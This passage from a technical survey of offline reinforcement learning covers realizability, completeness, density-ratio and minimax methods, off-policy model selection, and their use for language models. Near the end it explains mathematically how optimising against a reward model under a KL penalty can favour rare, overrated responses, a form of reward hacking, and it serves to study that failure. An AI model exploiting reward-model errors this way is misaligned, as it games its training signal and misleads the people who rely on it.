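The third condition is low Bellman rank, which means the average Bellman error of any f under any policy is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for f. It also requires unusual data, in which each record contains two independent tuples from the same randomly chosen policy. The product of their Bellman errors then has the right mean, as in double sampling, but the two tuples need not share a state. Coverage must hold for the policies' vectors. Liu and colleagues prove that without either requirement the sample size can't be polynomial, even with a constant value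 gap. The bound on Est is only of order 1/√n here, so with a value gap the loss shrinks as n^(−1/4).

A gap also helps the learner compete only with the optimal policy. Suppose that, in the lower-bound construction, the learner knows that u gives a mean reward of 0.6 and v gives 0.5, but not which action leads to s_B. Let the comparison policy take whichever action leads there and then choose z. The log covers this policy well, but the number of samples needed to match it still grows with m. Version-space pessimism can compete with any covered policy, so assuming only Q* ∈ F gives a weaker guarantee.

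### Conservative Q-Learning with function approximation

The decomposition also led to the first sample bound for CQL beyond problems with few states. In the form that Liu and colleagues analyse, the learner minimises

E_D[ f(s) − f(s,a) ] + λ · E_D[ ( f(s,a) − (T̂f)(s,a) )² ]

over f in F. Here E_D is the average over the log, and T̂f is the function in the helper class G that best fits the labels of f. The value f(s) is the largest regularised value that any action distribution attains in s, with a KL penalty of weight α.

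The second term keeps the Bellman error small, and the first makes the estimate pessimistic. If the Bellman error is near zero, f(s,a) is close to the reward plus the expected value of f at the next state, so the average of f(s) − f(s,a) is close to the average of f(s) − r − f(s'). If the log comes from running policies, the values of successive states cancel in this average, leaving f(s_0) minus the average logged return, up to scaling. The logged return doesn't depend on f, so minimising the first term lowers f(s_0). CQL is therefore a form of value-centric pessimism, and regularisation prevents the bad decisions that this pessimism could otherwise cause.

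Under Q* ∈ F and completeness, the loss in regularised return is at most of order

(H⁴/α²) · ( λ·H²·log(|F||G|/δ)/n + H·C*/λ )

A larger λ enforces the Bellman equation more closely but weakens the pessimism. The best λ grows as √n and gives a loss of order (H⁴/α²)·√(H³·C*·log(|F||G|/δ)/n). A larger α improves this bound, but the guarantee then applies to an objective that penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily.

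## Density-ratio realizability: a second function class for the coverage ratio

The coefficient C_π is the largest value of the ratio

w^π(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

A bound on C_π limits this ratio but doesn't determine its value at any particular pair. Density-ratio realizability assumes that a second function class W contains w^π. For a given policy, this assumption applies to a single function, whereas completeness applies to the Bellman update of every f in F.

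### Marginalised importance sampling

A learner that knew w^π could compute the return of π by reweighting the logged rewards:

J(π) = E_μ[ w^π(s,a) · r ] / (1−γ)

This is marginalised importance sampling, the weighting by visits that Liu, Tang and colleagues proposed. The weights never exceed C_π, however long the horizon. Suppose the clinic's log contains the four state-action pairs equally often and π always treats. Then w^π is 1 for treating an ill patient, 3 for treating a well patient and 0 for waiting. The formula gives (1/4 × 3)/0.1 = 7.5, the correct return.

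The same weights turn the earlier identity for the error of a value estimate into an average over the log:

E[ f(s_0,π) ] − J(π) = E_μ[ w^π(s,a) · ( f(s,a) − r − γ f(s',π) ) ] / (1−γ)

Given (s,a), the term in the inner parentheses has mean f − T^π f. Because this term isn't squared, single transitions give an unbiased estimate, without the variance term that made a helper class necessary.

The learner doesn't know w^π, so it tries every weight in W. It picks the f̂ in F for which the largest weighted average, in absolute value, is smallest. Q^π has zero Bellman error everywhere, so its averages are all close to zero. Since w^π is one of the weights, a low score also limits the error of the estimated return. If every weight in W lies between 0 and C_π, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all |F||W| combinations gives

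| E[ f̂(s_0,π) ] − J(π) | ≤ 2·C_π·V_max/(1−γ) · √( 2·log(2|F||W|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1−δ. For evaluating a policy, Q^π ∈ F and w^π ∈ W therefore replace completeness. Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, credit results of this type to *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* and to a 2020 paper by Uehara, Huang and Jiang. They also note that W need not contain the ratio itself. It is enough if some weighted average of members of W equals it, because the estimated error is linear in w.

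W has to contain something close to the right weight, w^π. With equal weights on the clinic's uniform log, the Bellman errors of the constant 5 cancel, and the learner would accept this constant even though its estimate of the return is off by 2.5. With the weights w^π, the Bellman errors don't cancel, so the learner can detect the mistake.

The learner can also search for a weight and use F to test it. For every function f, w^π satisfies the balance equation

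E_μ[ w^π(s,a) · ( f(s,a) − γ f(s',π) ) ] = (1−γ) · E[ f(s_0,π) ]

A weight that satisfies this for f = Q^π alone gives the right return, because Q^π(s,a) − γQ^π(s',π) has the same mean as the reward.

### Learning a policy through a linear programme

Evaluating every candidate policy this way and choosing the best would again require assumptions about many functions, since either F must contain every candidate's Q-function or W must contain every candidate's ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoids these assumptions by solving for the optimal occupancy directly.

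A non-negative function d(s,a) is the occupancy of some policy exactly when, in every state s,

Σ_a d(s,a) = (1−γ)·d_0(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')·d(s',a')

Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programme: maximise E_d[R] subject to these constraints. Zhan and colleagues subtract a penalty for departing from the log. With a quadratic penalty, the objective is

E_d[ R ] − (α/2) · E_μ[ (d/μ)² ]

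Introducing a multiplier v(s) for each constraint and writing w for d/μ gives

L_α(v,w) = (1−γ)·E[ v(s_0) ] + E_μ[ w(s,a)·( r + γ v(s') − v(s) ) ] − (α/2)·E_μ[ w(s,a)² ]

The learner replaces the expectations with averages over the log, then chooses the ŵ in W that maximises the objective's minimum over v in a class V. At state s, its policy chooses action a with probability proportional to ŵ(s,a) times the frequency of a in the log at s.

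Both components of the saddle point of L_α must be realizable: w_α*, the density ratio of the policy that is optimal for the penalised objective, and v_α*, the corresponding multiplier. At α = 0 they would be an optimal policy's density ratio and the optimal state values. For α > 0, v_α* is not an ordinary value function, and Chen and Jiang object that it doesn't satisfy any Bellman equation, which makes the assumption hard to interpret.

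We can compute both w_α* and v_α* for the clinic with the uniform log. For every α up to 6/11, the penalised optimum still treats every ill patient, and w_α* is 1 for treating an ill patient, 0 for making one wait and 1.5 for both well pairs. But v_α* changes with α, and is 7.5 − 13.75α for an ill patient and 10 − 15α for a well one. With α = 0.1, V must contain the function with values 6.125 and 8.5 instead of the true 7.5 and 10. Zhan and colleagues prove that, in general, w_α* stops changing once α is below some positive threshold, and v_α* then differs from the true values by an amount of order α. However, the threshold depends on the environment, and the learner doesn't know it.

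Two functions are enough because a saddle point over all functions is still a saddle point when V and W are restricted, as long as both halves remain. If e bounds the sampling error of L_α for all pairs in V × W, then L_α(v_α*,ŵ) is at most 2e below its maximum. The quadratic penalty makes L_α curve downwards in w, so

‖ŵ − w_α*‖_μ ≤ √( 4e/α )

Since e shrinks as 1/√n, the distance shrinks as n^(−1/4), and the loss relative to the penalised optimum is proportional to this distance. Coming within ε of the true optimum also requires an α of order ε, which raises the required sample size from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε⁶.

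So far the log must cover both the optimal policy and the penalised one. Zhan and colleagues remove the extra requirement by capping w at a chosen B, which changes the two functions that V and W must contain. The learner then competes with the best policy whose coefficient is at most B. For B = C* and a log that follows the occupancy of a logging policy, a loss of at most ε·V_max takes on the order of

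C*⁶ · log(|V||W|/δ) / ( ε⁶ · (1−γ)⁶ )

samples. With C* = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million functions in each class, this is about 2 × 10^15. The corresponding expression for version-space pessimism is about 600,000, but that method needs completeness and the Q-functions of all candidate policies.

Without the penalty, the objective can be the same for a valid weight and an impossible one, as in a counterexample by Zhan and colleagues. Action L leads to state B, which has reward 1, and action R leads to state C, where one of two actions earns 1. The log contains both first actions and B but not C. All three states have value 1, so if V contains only these values, the unpenalised objective is the same for a weight that puts its mass on L and then B as for an impossible weight that puts its mass on R and then B. The learner may therefore choose R and then have to guess which action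 earns the reward in C. With α > 0, only one weight maximises the objective at v_α*, so this tie cannot arise.

### A gap instead of a penalty

Chen and Jiang keep the ordinary Q* and the ordinary ratio w* of the optimal policy, and work with episodes of H steps. Their method discards every f in F that has a large weighted average Bellman error for some w in W, then picks the remaining function with the lowest starting value. If Q* ∈ F and w* ∈ W, this value is close to the optimal return. However, the method may still not identify the optimal policy. If two first actions tie under the chosen function and one of them leads to a state outside the log, the function's greedy policy may take that action.

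A gap fixes this. Suppose that in every state the chosen function f̂ values its greedy action at least Δ above all others, and that its average Bellman error along the optimal policy's path is at most e at each step. Each state on that path where f̂ prefers a different action adds at least Δ to f̂'s starting value. If M is the expected number of such states,

(starting value of f̂) ≥ J(π*) − H·e + Δ·M

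Q* survives the screening, so the starting value of f̂ is at most J(π*), and therefore M ≤ H·e/Δ. One wrong action costs at most H, which bounds the loss by H²·e/Δ. In total the learner needs

8·C²·H⁷·log(2|F||W|H/δ) / ( ε²·Δ² )

tuples, where C now bounds the weights in W. With C = 2, H = 20, Δ = 0.5, ε = 2 and the same class sizes and δ as before, this is about 1.4 × 10^12.

The argument uses the gap of f̂ rather than that of Q*, so the learner first removes every function with a gap below Δ. It must choose Δ small enough to keep Q*. Chen and Jiang suggest trying successively smaller values of Δ and testing each resulting policy in a few online episodes, while Liu and colleagues' 2026 method does not need to know Δ. Chen and Jiang's bound still holds if Q* has ties in states that no weight in W emphasises, because they measure F's approximation error by weighted averages.

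### Soft Q-functions

Uehara, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage*, penalise the policy's KL divergence from the logging policy π_D, as in the analysis of Conservative Q-Learning. The soft Q-function q_α* then satisfies

q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ α·log Σ_a' π_D(a'|s')·exp( q(s',a')/α ) ]

Their method minimises E_μ[q²]/2 subject to this equation on the logged pairs. The square makes the solution unique, so the learner recovers q_α* itself under μ rather than just a function with a small Bellman error. The root-mean-square error shrinks as n^(−1/4).

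Here the second class contains a multiplier l_α* instead of a density ratio. It is constructed by weighting each logged pair by q_α*, following the soft-optimal policy from there, summing the discounted distributions over all time steps, and dividing by μ. Because this construction starts from the logged pairs instead of the usual starting states, the multiplier can be finite when w* is not. For instance, if a trial enrolled younger patients than the clinic treats, the ratio for older patients is infinite, but a linear model may still extrapolate to them. Zhan and colleagues' method can't handle this case because it estimates the ratio explicitly.

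Uehara and colleagues also analyse the limit α = 0 under a soft margin condition, which requires that, along the optimal policy's path, the probability of a positive gap smaller than t is at most (t/t_0)^β for constants t_0 and β. The condition allows exact ties, and in continuous state spaces it is more plausible than a fixed gap.

| Method | Value class contains | Second class contains | Further condition | Samples grow as |
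|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | v_α* | w_α* | none | 1/ε⁶ |
| Chen and Jiang | Q* | w* | gap Δ in every state | 1/(ε²Δ²) |
| Uehara and colleagues, α > 0 | q_α* | l_α* | π_D often enough takes the optimal actions | 1/ε⁸ |
| Uehara and colleagues, α = 0 | Q* | l_0* | the same, plus a soft margin | 1/ε^(2+4/β) |

### The planted subset again

These results don't contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In the high-value environments of their first construction, the optimal policy visits only the planted intermediate states. If it always takes the same action there, the ratio for that action is 4γ(1−γ)/θ, or 1.44 for γ = 0.9 and θ = 1/4. The ratio is 0 on unplanted states, so w* identifies every planted state, which is information the learner lacks.

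A class W that is realizable for the whole family must therefore contain one function for every possible subset. With 100 intermediate states, there are about 2 × 10^23 such subsets. With N states, log|W| is about 0.56·N, so for a trillion states every bound in this section is at least of order 10^11. Zhan and colleagues report that Foster and colleagues had themselves noted that a realizable weight class would be large enough to explain the dependence on the number of states.

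A coarser weight that treats planted and unplanted states alike doesn't help, because both functions in F still fit the logged transitions from intermediate states perfectly on average.

Density-ratio realizability is a strong assumption when no observable feature distinguishes reachable states from unreachable ones. It is much milder when the ratio depends on a few known features, such as a patient's age and condition.

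### Fitting the ratio without completeness

The balance equation tests a candidate weight only through the functions in F. To recover w^π itself, not just the return, earlier minimax methods needed a class of test functions rich enough to rule out every wrong candidate, which is again a kind of completeness. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, July 2026) proposed an iterative method that needs no test functions.

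The method, FORE, uses the fact that an occupancy reproduces itself. If one starts with probability 1−γ from the initial distribution, and otherwise moves one step on from a pair drawn from d^π, the result is again d^π. Given a current estimate w_k, FORE reweights the log by w_k, moves one step forward under π, mixes in the starting pairs, and fits a new ratio to the result. The new ratio is proportional to exp(h), where h minimises

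log E_μ[ exp(h(s,a)) ] − (1−γ)·E[ h(s_0,a_0) ] − γ·E_μ[ w_k(s,a)·h(s',a') ]

over a class of candidate log-ratios, with a_0 and a' drawn from π. Every term is an average over starting states or single transitions.

FORE avoids the mismatch between distances that can make fitted Q-evaluation diverge, because both of its steps use the KL divergence. Moving two distributions through the same transitions never increases the divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution multiplies it by at most γ. If the class of log-ratios is convex and contains the true log-ratio, fitting doesn't increase the divergence from the true distribution. With unlimited data, each round therefore multiplies this divergence by at most γ, even if the intermediate ratios lie outside the class.

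For log-ratios that are linear in d features, reweighting the rewards then gives the return to within order V_max/(1−γ)·√(d/n), up to logarithms and constants that depend on the range of the ratios. This requires no value class, but the theorem assumes that the log covers the starting pairs and the pairs that follow logged ones under π, that the log-ratios are bounded, and that w^π is positive wherever there is data and rarely close to zero. Constant treatment violates positivity on the clinic's uniform log, because its ratio for waiting is zero. The learner can fix this by dropping the tuples with waiting, but in the planted-subset problem it would have to drop the unplanted states, which it can't identify.

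A fitted ratio ŵ can also correct a fitted value function f. Subtracting the estimated error from the estimated return leaves an error of

E_μ[ (w^π − ŵ)·(f − T^π f) ] / (1−γ)

which is zero if either ŵ or f is exact, and otherwise is at most a product of two errors. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested FORE on a two-dimensional Gaussian problem with a value class that is realizable but incomplete. With 10,000 transitions, fitted Q-evaluation had a root-mean-square error of about 42,000. Reweighting its regressions by the FORE ratio reduced this to 0.052. Using the FORE ratio to reweight the rewards directly gave an error of 0.43, while an earlier minimax method that also estimates the ratio gave 0.32. A minimax method that estimates the Q-function had the lowest error, 0.025, so the reason to prefer FORE is its weaker assumptions more than its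 accuracy in this test.

### Stopping at the first uncovered pair

If π reaches pairs outside the support of μ, no amount of data determines w^π. Van der Laan and Kallus instead estimate the return of π up to the first uncovered pair, with all later rewards set to zero. When rewards are non-negative, this is a lower bound on J(π). If T is the time of the first uncovered pair and rewards are at most 1, J(π) exceeds the bound by at most E[γ^T]/(1−γ).

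Suppose the clinic's log comes from a policy that always treats, while π always treats well patients but treats ill patients with probability 1/2. The covered part of a trajectory ends when π first decides to wait. The stopped return is 2.14 and E[γ^T] is 0.71, so J(π) lies between 2.14 and 9.29, and its true value is 6.

To find the uncovered pairs, the method trains a classifier in each round to separate logged pairs from those that π reaches. It also caps very large ratios. The classifier class must approximate the right rule for every ratio that the iteration might produce, so the method again requires a condition on many functions. Van der Laan and Kallus compare this condition to completeness, although it concerns a yes-or-no rule instead of a Bellman update. In simulations with missing coverage and 10,000 samples, the median error was 0.032 for the stopped ratio and 0.63 for ordinary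 FORE with its ratios capped afterwards.

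## Whether the conditions can be checked, and their use for language models

A log can sometimes show that realizability, completeness or concentrability fails, but it generally can't confirm that any of them holds. Some of the substitute conditions are easier to check. Language models are a special case, because their transitions are known.

### Coverage of policies that nobody has run

The concentrability coefficient C is a maximum over all policies, most of which nobody has run. For example, if a drug never appears in a clinic's records, the records can't show which patient conditions it leads to, or how often a policy that prescribes it would reach them.

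One-step problems are an exception, because anyone who knows the logging policy can compute C from its action probabilities if the logged contexts come from the usual distribution. Over several steps, knowing the logging policy gives only the upper bound from importance sampling, which grows exponentially with the number of steps and can be far larger than C.

For a single given policy, the learner can estimate the ratio w^π, for example with FORE, but different settings give different estimates. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, choose among such estimates on held-out data. They check how far each candidate w_a violates the balance equation, using log(w_a/w_b) as the test function for every other candidate w_b. If w_b is the true ratio, the violation is at least 1−γ times a KL-type divergence between w_a and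 the truth. The learner selects the candidate whose worst violation is smallest, after subtracting a penalty that limits the influence of bad comparisons. With M candidates and n held-out transitions, the distance from the selected ratio to w^π is at most of order

1/(1−γ) · ( distance of the best candidate + √(log M / n) )

They also discard ratios with a small effective sample size, which is n times the squared mean of the weights divided by their mean square. Their experiments use a threshold of 5% of n. For weights with mean 1, this excludes ratios with a mean square above 20, and the mean square can replace C in the bounds. But the calculation uses only logged pairs, so the effective sample size can be large even if the policy often goes where there are no data. The guarantee therefore assumes that the log covers the starting pairs and the pairs that follow logged ones under π.

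### Two processes with the same log

A small example shows why a log can't confirm realizability or completeness. The process has one action and N equally likely starting states. Each starting state leads either to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or to Y, which gives no reward. In the first version, every visit to a starting state leads to X or Y with probability 1/2. In the second, each starting state always leads to the same place, chosen in advance by a coin toss. Half of the logged tuples begin in starting states, a quarter in X and a quarter in Y, so C = 2 in both versions.

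Let γ = 0.9, and let F contain only the function f, which equals 4.5 in every starting state, 10 in X and 0 in Y. In the first version, f = Q*, so F is realizable and complete. In the second, the true value of each starting state is either 9 or 0, so F is neither realizable nor complete, and f has a Bellman error of size 4.5 in every starting state.

As long as no starting state appears twice, the two logs have exactly the same distribution. With a trillion starting states and 10,000 tuples, the probability of a repeat is about 1 in 80,000. No test on such a log can tell whether any of these properties holds. (The average return is about 4.5 in both versions, so f still evaluates the policy well, although it is wrong about every individual starting state in the second.)

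A learner can still use a log to refute completeness. For a given f, it can fit the labels r + γ max_a' f(s',a') once with F and once with a richer class. If a function from the richer class predicts held-out labels clearly better than every function in F, Tf is not in F. If no such function is found, the learner can conclude little. It could measure the Bellman error of f if it assumed that the richer class contains Tf, but this is the helper-class assumption again.

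### Conditions that the log does reveal

For linear classes and a fixed policy, several conditions depend only on averages of features, which can be estimated from a log. One is feature coverage, which is not enough without completeness. Another is a lower bound on σ, the smallest singular value of the LSTDQ matrix, which is enough if the class is realizable. Jiang and Xie warn that σ is hard to interpret. It is zero if one feature is redundant, it changes when the features are rescaled, and little is known about when it is large unless the log comes from the evaluated policy.

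Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, derived a similar condition for fitted Q-evaluation. Let the rows of Φ be the features of the logged pairs, and the rows of Φ⁺ those of the pairs that follow under π. Without regularisation, each round multiplies the error in the parameters by γL, where

L = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀΦ⁺

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, L = 6/5, which gives the earlier growth factor of 6γ/5. The learner can compute L from the log and check whether the powers of γL grow.

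If the class is realizable, errors stay bounded when the log covers the starting features and one step under π multiplies the mean square of every linear function of the features by less than 1/γ². For γ = 0.99, 1/γ² is about 1.02, so the mean square can grow by at most about 2%. In a simulation with 100 random features and this discount factor, errors grew exponentially over 100 rounds, even though the log contained every feature direction. They grew more slowly with 200 transitions than with 100.

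### Errors with pre-trained features

Wang and colleagues then tested whether errors also grow when the features come from a neural network trained on the task. On each of six standard control tasks, including CartPole and simulated walking robots, they trained an agent online. They used its final policy as the one to evaluate and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. These features should be able to represent the policy's value function well.

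Every log contained a million transitions from the evaluated policy, and most also contained transitions from a random policy or a weaker one. The table gives the root-mean-square error of a least-squares temporal difference method when the additional transitions came from a random policy. The average true values were about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d, two of the simulated robots.

| Random transitions added | Hopper | Walker2d |
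|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The evaluated policy supplied at least a third of every log, so adding random data lowered its coverage by at most a factor of 3. If completeness held, the error bound would grow by a factor of at most √3, about 1.7. The error grew by a factor of 7.7 on Hopper and 4.9 on Walker2d. Poor coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the growth. A lack of completeness is a plausible cause, although the experiment didn't test for it.

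Fitted Q-evaluation was less stable. Wang and colleagues combined the original log with a million transitions from each of four weaker policies per task. The error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 cases. In 19 of the 24, it exceeded the difference in value between the evaluated policy and the weaker one, so the estimate was too inaccurate to compare the two.

The researchers used the true values to choose the best regularisation strength, an advantage that a practitioner with only a log doesn't have.

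### Choosing among trained value functions

Tuning therefore requires choosing among trained value functions on held-out data. Jiang and Xie point out that this is difficult even when there are only two candidates and one is exactly right, because the usual methods need a helper class.

The tournament from Xie and Jiang doesn't need one. Zhang and Jiang (2021) turned it into a practical method in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The main obstacle was the rounding resolution, which the theory sets using unknown quantities. If rounding is so fine that every group contains a single tuple, the score equals the squared difference between a function and its own label, including the unwanted variance. Coarser rounding averages out this variance, but if it is too coarse, rounding errors dominate. Zhang and Jiang try several resolutions and use the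 one with the lowest score.

The experiments tested the method on five Atari games and four simple control problems, with 10 or 15 candidate policies per run. With 50,000 transitions, the tournament ranked the Atari policies about as well as fitted Q-evaluation did with a million. It also did much better than the squared difference between a function and its own labels, even on two control problems with deterministic transitions, where that measure has no variance problem.

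No selection method consistently beat a random ranking on simulated robots with continuous actions, because the candidate value functions were poor. Zhang and Jiang then refitted these functions with fitted Q-evaluation on a million transitions. Ranking policies by the refitted values alone worked as well as the tournament, so the refitting accounts for most of the improvement. The tournament still helped choose among fits with different settings, where it matched or beat the best single setting.

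Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replaced the grouping with LSTDQ. To compare two candidates for Q^π, they use the candidates themselves as the two features. If one of them is Q^π, it is linear in these features, so realizability holds automatically. For candidates Q_1, …, Q_m, this leads to the score

max_k | E_μ[ Q_k(s,a) · ( Q_i(s,a) − r − γ Q_i(s',π) ) ] |

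and the learner selects the Q_i with the lowest score. In the clinic with the uniform log, let π always treat and let the candidates be Q^π and the constant 5. The constant's Bellman error is 0.5 on both ill pairs and −0.5 on both well pairs. Multiplied by the constant 5, these errors average to zero, but multiplied by Q^π they average to −0.72. The constant therefore scores 0.72 and Q^π scores 0.

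The method needs no rounding, and its sample size grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for the tournament. But the error bound contains 1/σ, where σ is now the smallest singular value over the matrices that pair Q^π with another candidate. If a candidate is almost identical to Q^π, σ is close to zero and the bound is useless, even though choosing that candidate would do no harm.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues created 15 versions of Hopper with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of noise. One version served as the real environment, and the others supplied wrong value functions. With 3,200 transitions, the new method was the most reliable. Some alternatives did better in certain environments but failed badly in others. The original tournament mostly behaved like the squared difference between a function and its own labels, probably because there was too little data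 to form useful groups. Most methods improved as more of the data came from the evaluated policy.

In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues published another selector, pairwise Bellman validation, which multiplies by Q_i − Q_j instead of Q_j and subtracts a quadratic penalty. If Q_j is correct, Q_i − Q_j equals the error of Q_i. The selector's guarantee doesn't weaken when candidates are almost identical. It requires a condition on the policy's one-step transitions, which holds if the density ratio of the pairs that follow logged pairs to the logged pairs themselves is below 1/γ². A weighted version avoids this condition by estimating w^π.

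They compared the selectors on the released Hopper data and on four simulated robots from the DeepOPE benchmark. The table gives mean absolute errors in the estimated return. The DeepOPE errors are divided by the range of values among the reference policies. Liu and colleagues used the normalised variant of the LSTDQ selector in their main experiments.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
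|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTDQ selector, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTDQ selector, not normalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared difference from own label | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On Hopper the new selector is clearly better, but on DeepOPE the first three are almost equal. An average error of 60% of the range is too large to rank policies reliably, whether it comes from the selectors or from the candidates.

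### Language models: known transitions and enormous ratios

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added, so transitions are known and deterministic. The two-process example therefore can't occur, and the learner can measure Bellman errors without double sampling.

Coverage is much harder because the possible texts form a tree, so C grows exponentially with response length whatever the data. Only coverage of particular policies is realistic. Suppose the logged responses come from a reference model π_ref, and let π be the learned policy. Jiang and Xie note that when the state contains the whole history, the density ratio is the full importance weight, which here is the product of the token ratios π/π_ref over a prefix. State-based methods then lose most of their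 advantage.

The ratio of a prefix is the average ratio of its completions under π_ref, so it never exceeds the largest ratio among complete responses. Treating a whole response as a single action therefore doesn't make coverage worse. It also turns the problem into a contextual bandit, for which realizability and concentrability are enough.

Anyone with access to both models can compute the ratio for any response by adding up the differences in token log-probability and exponentiating the sum. If each token in a 200-token response is 10% more likely under π, the ratio is about 190 million. But nobody can compute the maximum ratio over all responses, and a sample may miss rare responses with enormous ratios.

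### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Training methods often penalise the KL divergence of π from π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives a particular response probability p, π gives it probability q, and the relative probabilities of all other responses are unchanged. Then

KL = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p))

A response of 20 tokens that each have probability 1% has probability p = 10^−40. If π writes it with probability q = 1%, the ratio q/p is 10^38, but the KL divergence is only 0.87. With a KL divergence of 10, π can write this response about 11% of the time.

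If a reward model is trained on responses from π_ref, its training data will almost certainly not include this response. Overrating the response by b raises the model's mean squared error under π_ref by only 10^−40·b², but raises the estimated reward of π by q·b. Optimising against the reward model can therefore favour such responses. Jiang and Xie report that studies of language models, including one by Huang and colleagues in 2024, found that KL penalties alone were not enough to keep a policy close to the data.

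Chi-squared regularisation, the subject of that study, penalises

χ² = E_{π_ref}[ (π/π_ref)² ] − 1

The unlikely response alone contributes q²/p = 10^36 to this expectation. If χ² is at most 10, q can be at most √(11p), or about 3 × 10^−20. The quadratic penalty of Zhan and colleagues has the same form.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under π is at most √(1+χ²) times its root-mean-square error under π_ref. If the root-mean-square error is 0.05 and χ² is 10, the average error is at most 0.17. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound.

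### One score, or a comparison of two responses

Human feedback usually concerns a complete response, not individual tokens. Ren and Xie use the total score of each trajectory to fit a reward for every step, and choose a policy pessimistically. Their method also works with preferences between two trajectories, if the probability of preferring one is a logistic function of the difference in total reward. The bound on the loss then has the same order in the horizon, the coverage ratio and the number of samples as it does with total scores, up to constants from the preference model.

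The lower bound of order H⁴/ε² trajectories holds even with deterministic transitions, two actions and a coverage ratio of at most 2. The large number of trajectories therefore comes from seeing one score per trajectory instead of H rewards. With H = 200 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of ε = 20, the upper bound is on the order of 4 million trajectories times the coverage ratio. The upper bounds also assume completeness for every candidate reward function. The theory covers offline learning in general, so for language models the coverage ratio is the ratio of responses described above.

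Comparisons can also allow a weaker realizability assumption. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt x as a context and the response a as an action. It assumes that the true reward is f*(x,a) + b*(x), where F contains f* but b* can be any function of the prompt. Since b* is the same for all responses to a prompt, it doesn't affect which response is best.

It can still distort a regression on individual scores. Suppose hard and easy prompts are equally common, there are two kinds of response, and F contains all functions that depend only on the kind of response.

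| | Reward of the better response | Reward of the worse response | Share of the better response in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Easy prompts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10% |

Regression on individual scores assigns each response its average logged reward, which is 0.27 for the better response and 0.73 for the worse one, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Regression on differences between responses to the same prompt recovers the true difference of 0.1.

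For finite classes, Lee and colleagues prove an error bound for individual scores that includes twice the smallest mean squared error achieved by any function in F. Their bound for differences doesn't include this term. Both bounds also include a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, so collecting more responses to the same prompts doesn't reduce it.

For linear classes, either method can be better. When responses to the same prompt have nearly the same features, the estimate from differences is noisy. Regression on individual scores can then be more accurate if F represents the full rewards well enough.
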